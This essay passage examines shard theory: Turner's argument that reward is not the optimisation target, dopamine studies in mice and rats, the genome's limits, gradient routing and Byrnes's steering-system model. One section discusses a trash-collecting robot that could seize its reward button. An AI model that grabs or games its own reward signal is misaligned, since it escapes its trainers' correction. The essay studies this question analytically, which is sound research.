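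Learning of this kind need not produce distinct shards. The essay *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory* (2022) asks why behaviour should split into shards at all. The calculation gives part of the answer, because learning in one situation has little effect on behaviour in another that shares few features with it. But how many features two situations share depends on how the brain represents them. A brain that treated pouches, cups and bottles alike as "drink" would learn one broad tendency where another brain learned three narrow ones, and shard theory does not predict which kind of brain Anna has.

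### Why reward need not become the goal

In the calculation, reward appears only in the update. The score that decides whether Anna reaches has terms for the pouch, the chair, the kitchen and her father, but none for reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner builds on this to argue that reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that get lots of reward and would also reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

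*An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory* explains this by distinguishing direct from amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out which action will bring the most reward each time it makes a choice. Policy gradients produce amortised optimisers, which do this work during training and store the results, much as someone who has memorised the multiplication table no longer has to calculate each product.

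Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Every press strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise trash, pick it up and drop it in. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these changes. It could now seize the button, but training has never strengthened thoughts about the button. If the robot cares about trash, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might replace that concern with another.

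Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Early on, the robot might have thought "trash leads to reward", and training would have strengthened this thought along with the others. But Turner argues that if the room is blue, the robot might equally have thought "trash leads to a blue wall". So an agent's success at getting reward in training does not show that it pursues reward.

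I think this much is sound, but reward differs from blue walls because it accompanies success in every room, while the walls change from room to room. Turner partly concedes this. If training covers many different tasks, he says, all of them may strengthen thinking about reward, while each task strengthens only its own specific habits. He replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Still, a human childhood covers many tasks, so his concession applies to people to some extent. Turner also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values about reward.

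He has corrected the essay twice. The original version held that policy gradients strengthen the computations that came before the reward. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Anna's first reach shows the difference. The weight on "kitchen" was zero at the time, so the kitchen contributed nothing to the reach, yet its weight rose as much as the weight on "pouch". In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a world model. (He later reassessed the argument for language models too.)

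The restriction matters because other algorithms select actions using forecasts of reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of every state's value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug is worth 100 and is 300 steps away, a cake worth 1 is five steps away, and each step reduces value by 1%. At the start, the drug is then worth 4.9 and the cake 0.95, so the agent goes for the drug.

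Turner answers that the theorems guaranteeing this result assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. This removes the guarantee, but a planner with a world model can learn that a drug would be rewarding without trying it, as Anna could by reading about heroin. She will be drawn to heroin if her brain scores plans by the reward it predicts from them, but she may not be if it scores them by learned influences that formed around juice, friends and books.

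Lang observes that some planning systems, such as MuZero, do appear to search for actions with a high predicted value. MuZero learns a model of a game and plans with it. A commenter on Lang's essay argues that a system can contain an evaluator without being preoccupied with it. A chess program, for example, can use an evaluator as a tool while most of its computation concerns things like pressure on the opponent's queen. That seems a fair description, but the program still plays the move its search rates highest. If the evaluator predicts reward accurately in every situation, the program's choices will look much like a reward optimizer's.

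In the juice pouch story, Anna has a world model and plans with it, so she is not the kind of learner for which Turner now makes the argument. Pope and Turner therefore need a further premise, that shards rather than forecasts of reward determine which plan a person chooses. They propose this, but it does not follow from the mathematics of policy gradients.

### What dopamine teaches

Some evidence on how brains learn from reward comes from dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release across wide areas. The standard theory is that it signals a reward prediction error,

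δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the state before. When juice comes as a surprise, δ is positive. When the baby has learned that her father's footsteps mean juice, the error moves to the footsteps and the juice itself produces none. If the juice then fails to come, δ is negative.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague found almost exactly this pattern in macaques in 1997. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55% to 80% of recorded dopamine neurons followed it. A later experiment provided evidence that dopamine causes learning. Rats that already know that one cue predicts food normally learn little about a second cue presented with it, an effect called blocking. When researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, the rats did learn about the second cue. Because of blocking, if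 Anna already expects juice at the sound of footsteps, she will learn little about the song her father sings as he walks in. The order of her experiences therefore affects which contexts acquire a drive.

The prediction error contains a forecast of reward, V. This is compatible with Turner's view, because the brain could use V only as a baseline during learning, like b in the calculation, and not to choose actions. The same signal would also fit a brain that chooses by comparing forecasts. Recent experiments offer evidence about which possibility is closer to the truth, and they also complicate this account of dopamine.

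In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) gave thirsty mice sweetened water shortly after a tone. The water came whatever the mice did, but they learned to collect it faster, partly by licking before it arrived. A REINFORCE-type model fitted the learning of nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters. The researchers then used light to roughly double the dopamine response to the water, in one group only when a mouse had licked early and in another only when it had not. If dopamine strengthens whatever an animal has just done, extra dopamine after early licking should produce more early licking. Instead, the mice that received it after licking early did less early licking than those that received it after not licking.

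Coddington and colleagues conclude that natural bursts of dopamine set how much the mouse learns from a trial, while a separate signal about its performance sets the direction. In the formula, dopamine would be α rather than r − b. A mouse that has prepared well can hardly do better than expected, so its errors tend to be negative, and a higher learning rate makes it learn more from them. When the researchers used stimulation several times stronger than a natural response, the result reversed and early licking increased. Some older experiments with strong stimulation may therefore have produced effects that ordinary rewards do not. The main comparison used small groups of five and six mice, but the design is good because the competing theories predict opposite results.

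Another dopamine signal appears not to involve value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. The signal behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. It shrank as the mice became practiced at the task and grew when they made a familiar movement in response to an unfamiliar sound. It did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected.

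This error has the same form as the bracketed term in the policy-gradient calculation, 1 − π, without the reward. An action that is 50% predictable gives an error of 0.5, and one that is 73% predictable gives 0.27. When Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice when they heard the same kind of sound. Triggering release when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice showed no sign of liking or disliking the stimulation.

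In the researchers' simulations, a learner with only this signal kept repeating its initial mixture of random choices. A learner with reward prediction errors mastered the task, and one with both signals mastered it faster. The mice seem to use both. Silencing the tail of the striatum did little early in training, but began to disrupt choices consistently once the animals were right more than about 65% of the time. Reward apparently establishes the habit, and repetition then stores it where reward no longer directly affects it. Associations in the corresponding part of the monkey brain last more than 100 days without reinforcement. For Anna, this would be a second way, besides the missing baseline, for a drive to outlast the reward that produced it.

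*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that dopamine can produce something like the forecasts of reward that a value-learning algorithm uses. Mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction led to a sound 70% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and these probabilities swapped without warning. The sound signalled that the mouse could lick for a burst of dopamine stimulation. Of 5,109 neurons recorded in the striatum of eight mice, about a fifth tracked the estimated value of turning left or right. However, policy-based and value-based models fitted the mice's choices equally well and gave similar estimates from trial to trial, so some of these neurons might be tracking a learned preference instead of a forecast.

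Pan-Vazquez and colleagues also found that the mice worked for the sound and not for the stimulation. The sound had become a conditioned reinforcer, a stimulus that can reinforce behaviour because it used to precede reward. Pope and Turner left conditioned reinforcers out of their essay, but they probably need them. If a kind word or a good mark at school can come to reinforce behaviour without providing any sugar, the theory can explain drives much further removed from the inherited circuits than the drive for juice.

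Two further findings suggest that Pope and Turner's division, in which prediction builds the world model and reward builds values, is too simple. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also follows errors in predicting cues with no value. The brain may also distribute credit more selectively than the calculation, which gives every feature present an equal share. *Dopamine as a teaching signal* (2025), a commentary on a study of mice learning a visual task, describes a model in which dopamine signals update only the connections from particular kinds of input. The model reproduces the different but systematic routes by which individual mice learned the task.

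Some neuroscientists reject the reward-error account. *The phantastic organ* (2026), a review of predictive processing, treats dopamine as a signal of confidence in the current plan. Unexpected success raises confidence and disappointment lowers it, so in many experiments the two accounts predict the same dopamine activity. Their predictions differ when information helps an animal choose but involves no reward. If dopamine signals confidence, such information should affect it too.

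Shard theory could still be true however most of these disputes are resolved, because it requires reward to strengthen tendencies in particular contexts but doesn't require dopamine to be the reward term in a particular equation. The experiments support this kind of strengthening for licking, wheel-turning and going left or right. They provide very little evidence about whether reward shapes plans in the same way, and most of the wants that make Anna's case interesting involve plans.

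### Older ideas and missing definitions

Critics have complained that shard theory is confused where it isn't repeating older ideas. They are largely right about its lack of originality. Predictive processing was already an account of how brains learn a model of the world and plan with it. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple parts in the 1980s. Neuroscientists had described the lamprey's striatum as a selector among competing bids from other regions, in almost the same words that Pope and Turner use. The new vocabulary also makes this earlier research harder to find for readers who know only the word "shard".

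Shard theory may also descend from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of stimuli and reinforcement. In the LessWrong discussion of *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory*, a critic charged that much of shard theory reinvents behaviourism for artificial agents, of which it is true. A defender replied that behaviourism is wrong and differs from shard theory in important ways. The juice story supports the defender. When Anna turns around for a pouch she cannot see, her behaviour depends on a world model that she learned partly without reinforcement, and strict behaviourism had no place for world models or for learning without reinforcement. The crude rule she started with is much closer to what behaviourism described.

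When shard theory correctly describes conditioning, that is also evidence for every older theory that describes conditioning. Shard theory can be true without being original, but support for shards in particular has to come from something the older theories do not predict. That requires defining shards precisely enough to yield predictions.

Lang quotes Chan's judgement that shard theory does not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. Lang also objects to the definition of shards as computations that were *useful* for getting reward. If Anna kicks just before she reaches, credit assignment will probably strengthen the kick too. The kick was useless, so by definition it belongs to no shard, although it came about in the same way as the reach. Lang concludes that "shard" is a name for some of what reinforcement produces, not yet a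 claim about it. Lang also reports Turner's comment that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

Shard theory covers a wide range of claims. Chan's nine theses, as listed in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), include three that someone could accept or reject separately: that shards mostly concern things in the world model and not pure sensations, that values depend heavily on the order of experience, and that changing the reward schedule can reliably shape an agent's final values.

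Pope and Turner tried to show that shard theory rules some things out. They invented a false fact, that people become timid near tall sunflowers, and pointed out that the theory cannot explain it because ordinary lives contain no reinforcement that would link sunflowers to timidity. This constrains the theory when someone knows the history of reinforcement. But nobody knows that history for most adult values, and a theorist free to guess could explain the timidity by supposing that the person was once scolded in a field of sunflowers.

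Even someone who knew everything about a person's brain might not be able to say how many shards that person has. After her first sip, Anna's behaviour in the calculation depends on eight weights, four for reaching and four for looking away. Someone could call them one juice shard, or divide them into a pouch shard, a high-chair shard, a kitchen shard and a father shard. Both descriptions give the same figures of 73%, 62% and 50%, and the theory provides no basis for preferring either.

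## What the genome can specify directly

The juice pouch story starts with sugar on the tongue, which an inherited circuit can detect. Anna also fears death, loves her sister and would be angry if a friend cheated her. These feelings probably helped her ancestors' genes to spread, but in 2022 Turner argued that the genome almost certainly cannot build a circuit that, for example, issues reward whenever she thinks about helping her sister. Shard theory needs something like this argument, because if genes could attach reward to any thought that mattered for fitness, we would need learning to explain much less of what people value.

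### Information inaccessibility

Turner starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system to care about trees, and they expect it to learn a fairly human concept of a tree. They could write a rule that counts the trees in the system's world model, but they would have to write it before training, when nobody can tell which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

According to Turner, genes face the same obstacle:

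1. Concepts such as "death", "cheating" and "my family" belong to a world model that each person learns.
2. The brain probably stores that model in the cortex, where the fine wiring probably starts out random. The neurons that come to represent death therefore differ between Anna and her sister, and nothing in their genes predicts which neurons those will be.
3. An inherited circuit can respond to something only if genes can connect it to neurons whose position and meaning are predictable.
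4. So the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when Anna thinks about death and stays silent when she does not.

The third premise still allows the genome to specify responses to sensory input. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in the same place in everyone and always respond to light, so genes could connect them to a cute-face detector that triggers reward. But Turner thinks the genome cannot specify detectors for seeking power, cheating on a partner or having lower status than someone else.

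The conclusion concerns only direct specification. Turner could still be right even if Anna would come to fear death in almost any environment she could have grown up in, as long as the fear develops from cruder inherited ingredients. A critic complained that people could disagree about whether a given method counts as direct. Turner replied that the essay had explained what it meant by the term, in the fourth step above, but conceded that this might still leave some doubt. Another commenter proposed asking instead whether a genetic change could alter only how people think about seeking power. Pope answered that he and Turner accept that genes can make people seek power more or less, and that the mechanism is what matters.

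Turner lays out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. The first is that the genome has overcome the obstacle and that it can also be overcome in AI. The second is that the genome has overcome it in a way that engineers cannot copy. The third, which Turner chooses, is that the genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events.

One respondent defended the second. Genes could in principle carry a few compressed examples of trees, and the mature brain could search for the neuron that responded to them most strongly. The same method might work for death, described as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. The examples would only need to distinguish the right concept from other candidates, not define it. Turner replied that such schemes are possible but usually fail when someone tries to make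 them work, and that "serious illness" and "unable to act" are also learned concepts, which the genome would have the same trouble specifying. Pope added that adults often have to tell children that death is not a long sleep. He also thought that people can dislike death because it would take away everything else they care about, which seems enough to explain the fear without a special circuit.

### Congenitally blind people and Turner's changing estimate

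The second premise has a weak point. Concepts might form in predictable places relative to one another, with edge detectors in the first visual area, shape detectors next to them, and a concept of a person further along. Genes could then connect a circuit to the place where the person concept usually forms.

Turner answers that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss it. If that circuit were what made people care about others, blind people would care less, but they don't. So the circuit either has little to do with caring about people or does not exist.

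This is a good argument against one kind of circuit, but it assumes that the concept's location in the brain varies from person to person. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned congenitally blind adults who were feeling 3D-printed faces and other objects. Faces produced the strongest response in roughly the same part of the cortex that responds most to faces in sighted people. So at least one category has a fairly stable location even without visual experience. However, that location is coarse, and a circuit could not identify Anna's sister just from a patch of cortex that responds to faces in general.

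Turner has estimated the chance of being wrong. The original essay gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner raised the chance that genes access several interesting mental events to about 8%. On 29 August 2022, Turner lowered the estimate to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why newly hatched chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking innate. Daniel Lehrman replied that it grows out of movements the embryo makes inside the egg, and that calling it "innate" does not help explain how it develops. This seems a weak reason to lower the estimate, because every chick makes those movements, so pecking could evolve through them as reliably as through the wiring itself.

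In October 2024 Turner raised the estimate tenfold, to 30%, because of a discovery about artificial networks.

### Gradient routing

An artificial neural network learns by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on a training example. Training uses this result, called the gradient, to move the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Normally every example can change every part of the network, and nobody can predict where in the network a given concept will end up.

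Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, a paper with Turner as a co-author, restrict which examples can change which parts. They multiply the gradient by a mask α as it passes backwards through the network:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v).

L is the error, v is a unit in the network, and the sum runs over the units u that v feeds into. The mask can differ from one example to the next. Where α is 1, learning proceeds as usual, and where α is 0, that part of the network learns nothing from the example. The mask does not change how the network computes its answers.

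In a simple demonstration, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could redraw 5 to 9, but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

The result that bears most directly on Turner's argument comes from a language model. The model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and usually no single number in the list means anything recognisable. Before training, the researchers chose the first number as the location for the concept of California. Wherever the next word in the training text was "California", they confined learning in the middle layers to that number. After training, the number was most closely associated with "California", followed by words such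 as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not confined learning for those words. Raising the number made the model write about California.

Cloud and colleagues call the capture of related words "absorption." Once the chosen region has learned something useful, it also helps with similar examples, so little error remains on them for other regions to learn from.

A toy model shows what a brain would need for this to work. Suppose two patches of Anna's infant cortex can both learn to recognise faces. Their contributions should add up to 1, and each face raises the contribution of any patch that is able to learn by a quarter of the shortfall. If both patches always learn, each ends up contributing half. Now suppose an inherited face detector stops the right-hand patch from learning during the first ten faces. The left-hand patch reaches 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 0.94, and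 the two patches split the remainder once both can learn again. The left-hand patch ends up contributing 97%, and genes could connect a circuit to it. But if the detector instead stops the right-hand patch from learning on a random tenth of all faces throughout childhood, the left-hand patch ends up contributing only about 53%.

In this toy case, the result depends mostly on timing. Real networks can tolerate gaps in the labelling. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to two kinds of square on a small grid, with a separate module for each kind. They could steer it by switching off a module even when they had labelled only 1% of the squares. In a brain, the labels would still have to come from a signal with a predictable location, such as a crude detector wired to the eyes. Gradient routing therefore weakens Turner's second premise by showing that learned concepts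 can have predictable locations. It doesn't affect his third, and Turner says it is unclear whether the genome can or does use anything of the kind. The results also depend heavily on which data the researchers route and where, and removing knowledge from language models made them somewhat worse at other things.

### Byrnes's steering system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, accepts most of Turner's premises but reaches different conclusions. In a comment on Lawrence Chan's summary of shard theory, Byrnes more or less endorsed the claim that genes can hard-code only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. He and Turner disagree about how much those reactions can do once learning has connected them to concepts.

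Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and starts out producing nothing useful. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail and that generate reward. Each subsystem has its own sensory processing. A mouse's brainstem can detect an expanding dark shape overhead and make the mouse run, regardless of what its visual cortex has learned about birds.

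The connection between the two is a set of learned predictors, which Byrnes describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Each predictor receives the activity of the world model, x, as its input and produces an output ŷ. Its teacher is a signal s from the steering subsystem, such as the jolt of arousal that follows when the brainstem detects a scuttling shape. In the simplest form,

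ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ and Δwᵢ = α(s − ŷ)xᵢ.

Genes fix where the teaching signal comes from and where the output goes. Learning finds the inputs that predict the signal, so genes do not have to specify which of the many inputs means "spider". After Anna has encountered a few spiders, her concept of a spider is enough to drive the output. The output returns to the steering subsystem and can set off the same reaction, so she shudders when somebody tells her there is a spider behind her.

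Turner takes the genome's inability to find a concept as a reason to think inherited circuits cannot respond to it, but in Byrnes's model, learning connects the concept to the circuit. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains what this adds to ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose Anna gets negative reward from seeing a spider, but not from merely knowing one is there. She soon learns to close her eyes, because that stops the negative reward. If the predictor feeds into the reward circuit, her belief that a spider is near keeps producing negative reward, so she keeps trying to get away from the spider. On this view, people can receive reward just by thinking, as when someone realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment.

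Byrnes's model also needs a way to stop the predictors from learning the wrong associations. If Anna is daydreaming about her holiday when the brainstem detects a spider, the predictor might connect arousal with holidays. Byrnes proposes that the detector also forces her attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while she attends to what she sees. Setting the learning rate to zero at other times has much the same effect as a mask in gradient routing.

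The most ambitious part of the theory concerns other people. Inherited detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving raise a signal that means, roughly, "this is a person". For a fraction of a second, the signal draws attention away from Anna's own bodily feelings, so any concept of a feeling that becomes active probably belongs to the person she is looking at. A predictor that learned from her own pleasure and pain reads that concept, and the steering subsystem treats the result as the other person's state. Roughly, the reward is then

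reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure,

where friendship is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If her sister is in pain (−1), friendship is 1 and the meeting matters a good deal to Anna (arousal 2), she gets a reward of −2. The same pain in someone she hates gives +2.

*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's output into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is thinking about Anna when it fires.

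| | Not thinking about Anna | Thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval: she wants the friend to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

The theory predicts mistakes, including some familiar ones. People feel sorry for teddy bears, which have faces, and they can stop feeling sorry for a suffering stranger by looking away. Neither mistake should happen if the circuit behind sympathy had direct access to the concept "someone who is suffering". But these cases fit any theory in which sympathy has a crude trigger, not only Turner's.

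Byrnes calls the detectors, the predictors and the division of the brain rock-solid, but the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the neurons that raise the "person" signal, and a version of the paper from May 2026 still has "a sketch" in its title. Others also support the idea that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by a researcher who proposed something similar in 2016, adopts Byrnes's two subsystems.

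Some anatomical evidence supports the division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) reviews recent maps of every cell type in the brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most kinds of neuron. The review explains this by the same split between a learning subsystem, which grows by repeating a standard module, and a steering subsystem, which grows by adding custom parts. We would expect this variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem if genes wired many separate circuits there. This is weaker evidence about values, because the same regions also control breathing, posture and body temperature.

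### Inborn preferences, hunger and puberty

Turner and Byrnes both expect the brain to have inherited circuits that respond to simple signals. On the strictest learning account, these circuits respond to only a few signals, like sweetness and pain, and preferences for faces or mates are learned from experience. Newborn animals provide a test of this account because they have had so little experience.

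In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed moving points of light to chicks that had hatched in darkness and had never seen a pattern before. The chicks tended to approach points that moved like the joints of a walking hen rather than points that moved at random, but they approached points that moved like a walking cat just as readily. In earlier experiments by Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn, chicks reared in the dark preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one, but found a stuffed polecat about as attractive as the intact hen. After this crude start, the chick learns through imprinting the features of whatever large moving thing it sees in its first days, which is usually its mother but can be a person.

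Human newborns seem to be similar. Carolyn Goren and colleagues tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes and found that they turned their heads and eyes further to follow a schematic face than a scrambled one. Later experiments showed that newborns also prefer some patterns that look nothing like a face, as long as more of the elements are in the top half. Reactions to taste need even less of the brain, since babies born without most of their cortex still make the usual faces at sweet and bitter liquids.

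These results rule out a blank slate, which neither Pope nor Turner believes in. Shard theory can readily explain them, because a detector for top-heavy patterns is the kind of circuit that genes could wire to the retina. They even favour Turner's view over one in which the genome contains a concept of "mother", since a chick with that concept would not follow a polecat. Byrnes's theory also predicts crude detectors like these, so the experiments cannot distinguish it from shard theory.

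Circuits for hunger and thirst come closer to being specified directly by the genome. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that were not hungry. The mice began eating heavily within minutes, without any training. Yuki Oka and colleagues reported in 2015 that activating neurons in a nearby region made mice drink within seconds even when they were well hydrated, while activating a neighbouring group stopped thirsty mice from drinking. Animals evidently do not have to learn from scratch to eat when they are hungry.

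In the same year, Nicholas Betley, Sternson and colleagues found that mice avoid flavours and places experienced while their hunger neurons are active. So the neurons act as a teaching signal, much as shard theory requires. But their activity also fell sharply when the mice detected food or related cues, before eating. This fits Byrnes's model, in which information about what is about to happen reaches the hypothalamus and changes its signals. A learning account can explain the result if reward circuits respond to predictions as well as to the taste of food, but in the juice story they respond only to taste.

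Drives that appear at puberty suggest that reward circuitry is not complete at birth. In a 2013 study, Margaret Bell, Cheryl Sisk and colleagues tested whether male hamsters came to prefer a compartment where they had smelled a female's vaginal secretions. Adults with no sexual experience did, but juveniles did so only if they had received testosterone, which made a previously neutral smell rewarding.

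Pope attributes sexual desires mostly to changes in the reward circuitry over time, and perhaps to some inherited biases of attention. Once the smell has become rewarding, ordinary learning can produce the desire. This explanation works well for hamsters but less well for a fourteen-year-old who has a crush on a classmate and has never touched anyone, because the attraction came before any sexual reward that could have strengthened it. For learning to explain the crush, seeing or thinking about the classmate must already trigger reward. A detector wired to the eyes could trigger it at the sight of the classmate, but triggering it at the thought of them requires something like Byrnes's predictors.

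### The salt experiment

In all these cases, a defender of the learning account can point to some reward that might have come first. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment designed to rule out that explanation.

Researchers trained twelve rats in a chamber with three levers that slid out of the walls. The first lever appeared with a distinctive sound, and a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and the third by nothing. The rats did not have to press a lever to receive either liquid. After at least fifty pairings, they nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

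One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state well-fed laboratory rats never experience. The next day they presented the levers again without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever did not change significantly, and they went on ignoring the third. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever had lost most of its attraction.

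Nothing in the rats' past could have taught them to want that lever. Suppose the lever's learned value was −1, a squirt of salt was now worth +1, and each squirt closed a tenth of the remaining gap. After n squirts the lever's value would be 1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which first becomes positive at the seventh squirt, but the rats wanted the lever before they had received any squirts after salt's value changed.

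Changes in reward alone do not solve the problem. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, reward depends on how far the body is from its ideal sodium level:

r = D(before) − D(after),

where D increases with the distance from the ideal. If D is simply the distance, a mouthful that adds one unit is worth +1 to a rat that is six units short and −1 to a rat that already has enough. Recordings agree with this. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its baseline when they had enough sodium, and raised it above the usual response to sugar when they lacked it. A rat could therefore learn quickly to like salt once it had tasted it in the new state. But Robinson and Berridge's rats changed their behaviour *before* they tasted it.

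They use a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues' *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which combines what the animal has learned with its present state. For a cue that comes just before its outcome, one version is

Ṽ = r + log κ,

where r is the learned value and κ represents the state of the body. In the training state κ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −1 and deficiency raises κ to 7.4, the cue's value becomes +1. The equation describes the reversal without explaining why only the salt lever gained. For that, the rat must have learned that this lever means a salty taste, and must have inherited a circuit that makes an expected salty taste attractive when sodium is low.

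Byrnes explains the result in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* by proposing that a learned predictor sends the same "salt is coming" signal in both states, and that the steering subsystem responds with aversion in one and attraction in the other.

This is the hardest of these results for shard theory to accommodate. Shards form from past rewards, and the rats had had only unpleasant experiences with this lever. Pope and Turner could add an inherited circuit that evaluates expected tastes, and little else in their theory would have to change. But they would be conceding that, for salt, the rats' choices depended on an evaluation of what was about to happen and not on what reward had strengthened. The experiment is compatible with information inaccessibility, because salt signals follow a fixed pathway from the tongue to the brainstem, and a genetically specified circuit can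 use them without locating any concept in the cortex.

Twelve rats is a small group, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. The results with the third lever are evidence against such a general effect. Earlier experiments also provide evidence against it, since rats lacking sodium drank more of an almond or banana flavour they had previously tasted with salt.

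Other needs do not always work like this. Berridge's review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts Toates's suggestion in the 1980s that a cue for food or water draws its appeal partly from the animal's present hunger or thirst. Yet in one experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, rats seemed to need experience first. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested them thirsty instead of hungry, with neither action rewarded, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever, as the ordinary learning account predicts.

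Robinson and Berridge think the cue explains the difference. Their lever signaled that salt was coming whatever the rat did, while Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to choose an action by remembering how good its result had been. Byrnes suspects that delay and distraction matter more. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the squirt of salt came eight seconds after the lever appeared, with nothing in between. In Dickinson and Balleine's, the rat had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap.

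An accidental finding in one of Balleine's experiments supports Byrnes. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap to get the food. Their fullness controlled the last step, when the food was right behind the flap, while their lever pressing still followed past rewards. The smell of food at the flap might explain this, but a later experiment that deliberately varied the distance found the same pattern.

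Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening after too much wine. The next morning, thirsty again, he set off to find more watermelon and did not feel nauseous until he saw the stalls. If people generally work like this, Anna's inherited circuits can make the almond cake unappealing when she is full and it is in front of her, but they have much less influence over her plan to go to the bakery.

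## What the heritability of values shows

Almost everyone inherits the circuits for hunger, faces and sweetness, but people differ widely in what they value. Behaviour geneticists have found that, for most values they have measured, some of that difference comes from differences in DNA. This looks like a problem for shard theory, in which the genome supplies crude reward circuits and a person learns the rest.

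### Estimating heritability from twins

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic variation among its members:

h² = genetic variance / total variance.

Heritability concerns differences between people, not how a trait comes about. In *Heritability*, Byrnes uses the example of how many arms a person has. Genes build arms, but almost everyone has two and most exceptions are caused by accidents, so the heritability is low. Genes also affect temperament and looks, which affect marriages, so divorce is heritable even though no gene contains the concept of marriage.

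Twins make it possible to estimate heritability without looking at any DNA. Identical twins have practically all their genes in common, and fraternal twins on average half of those that vary between people. The simplest model divides the variance into three shares that add up to 1: A for genes whose effects simply add up, C for the environment that twins raised together have in common, and E for everything else, including measurement error. The expected correlations between twins are then

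r(identical) = A + C and r(fraternal) = A/2 + C,

which gives A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)].

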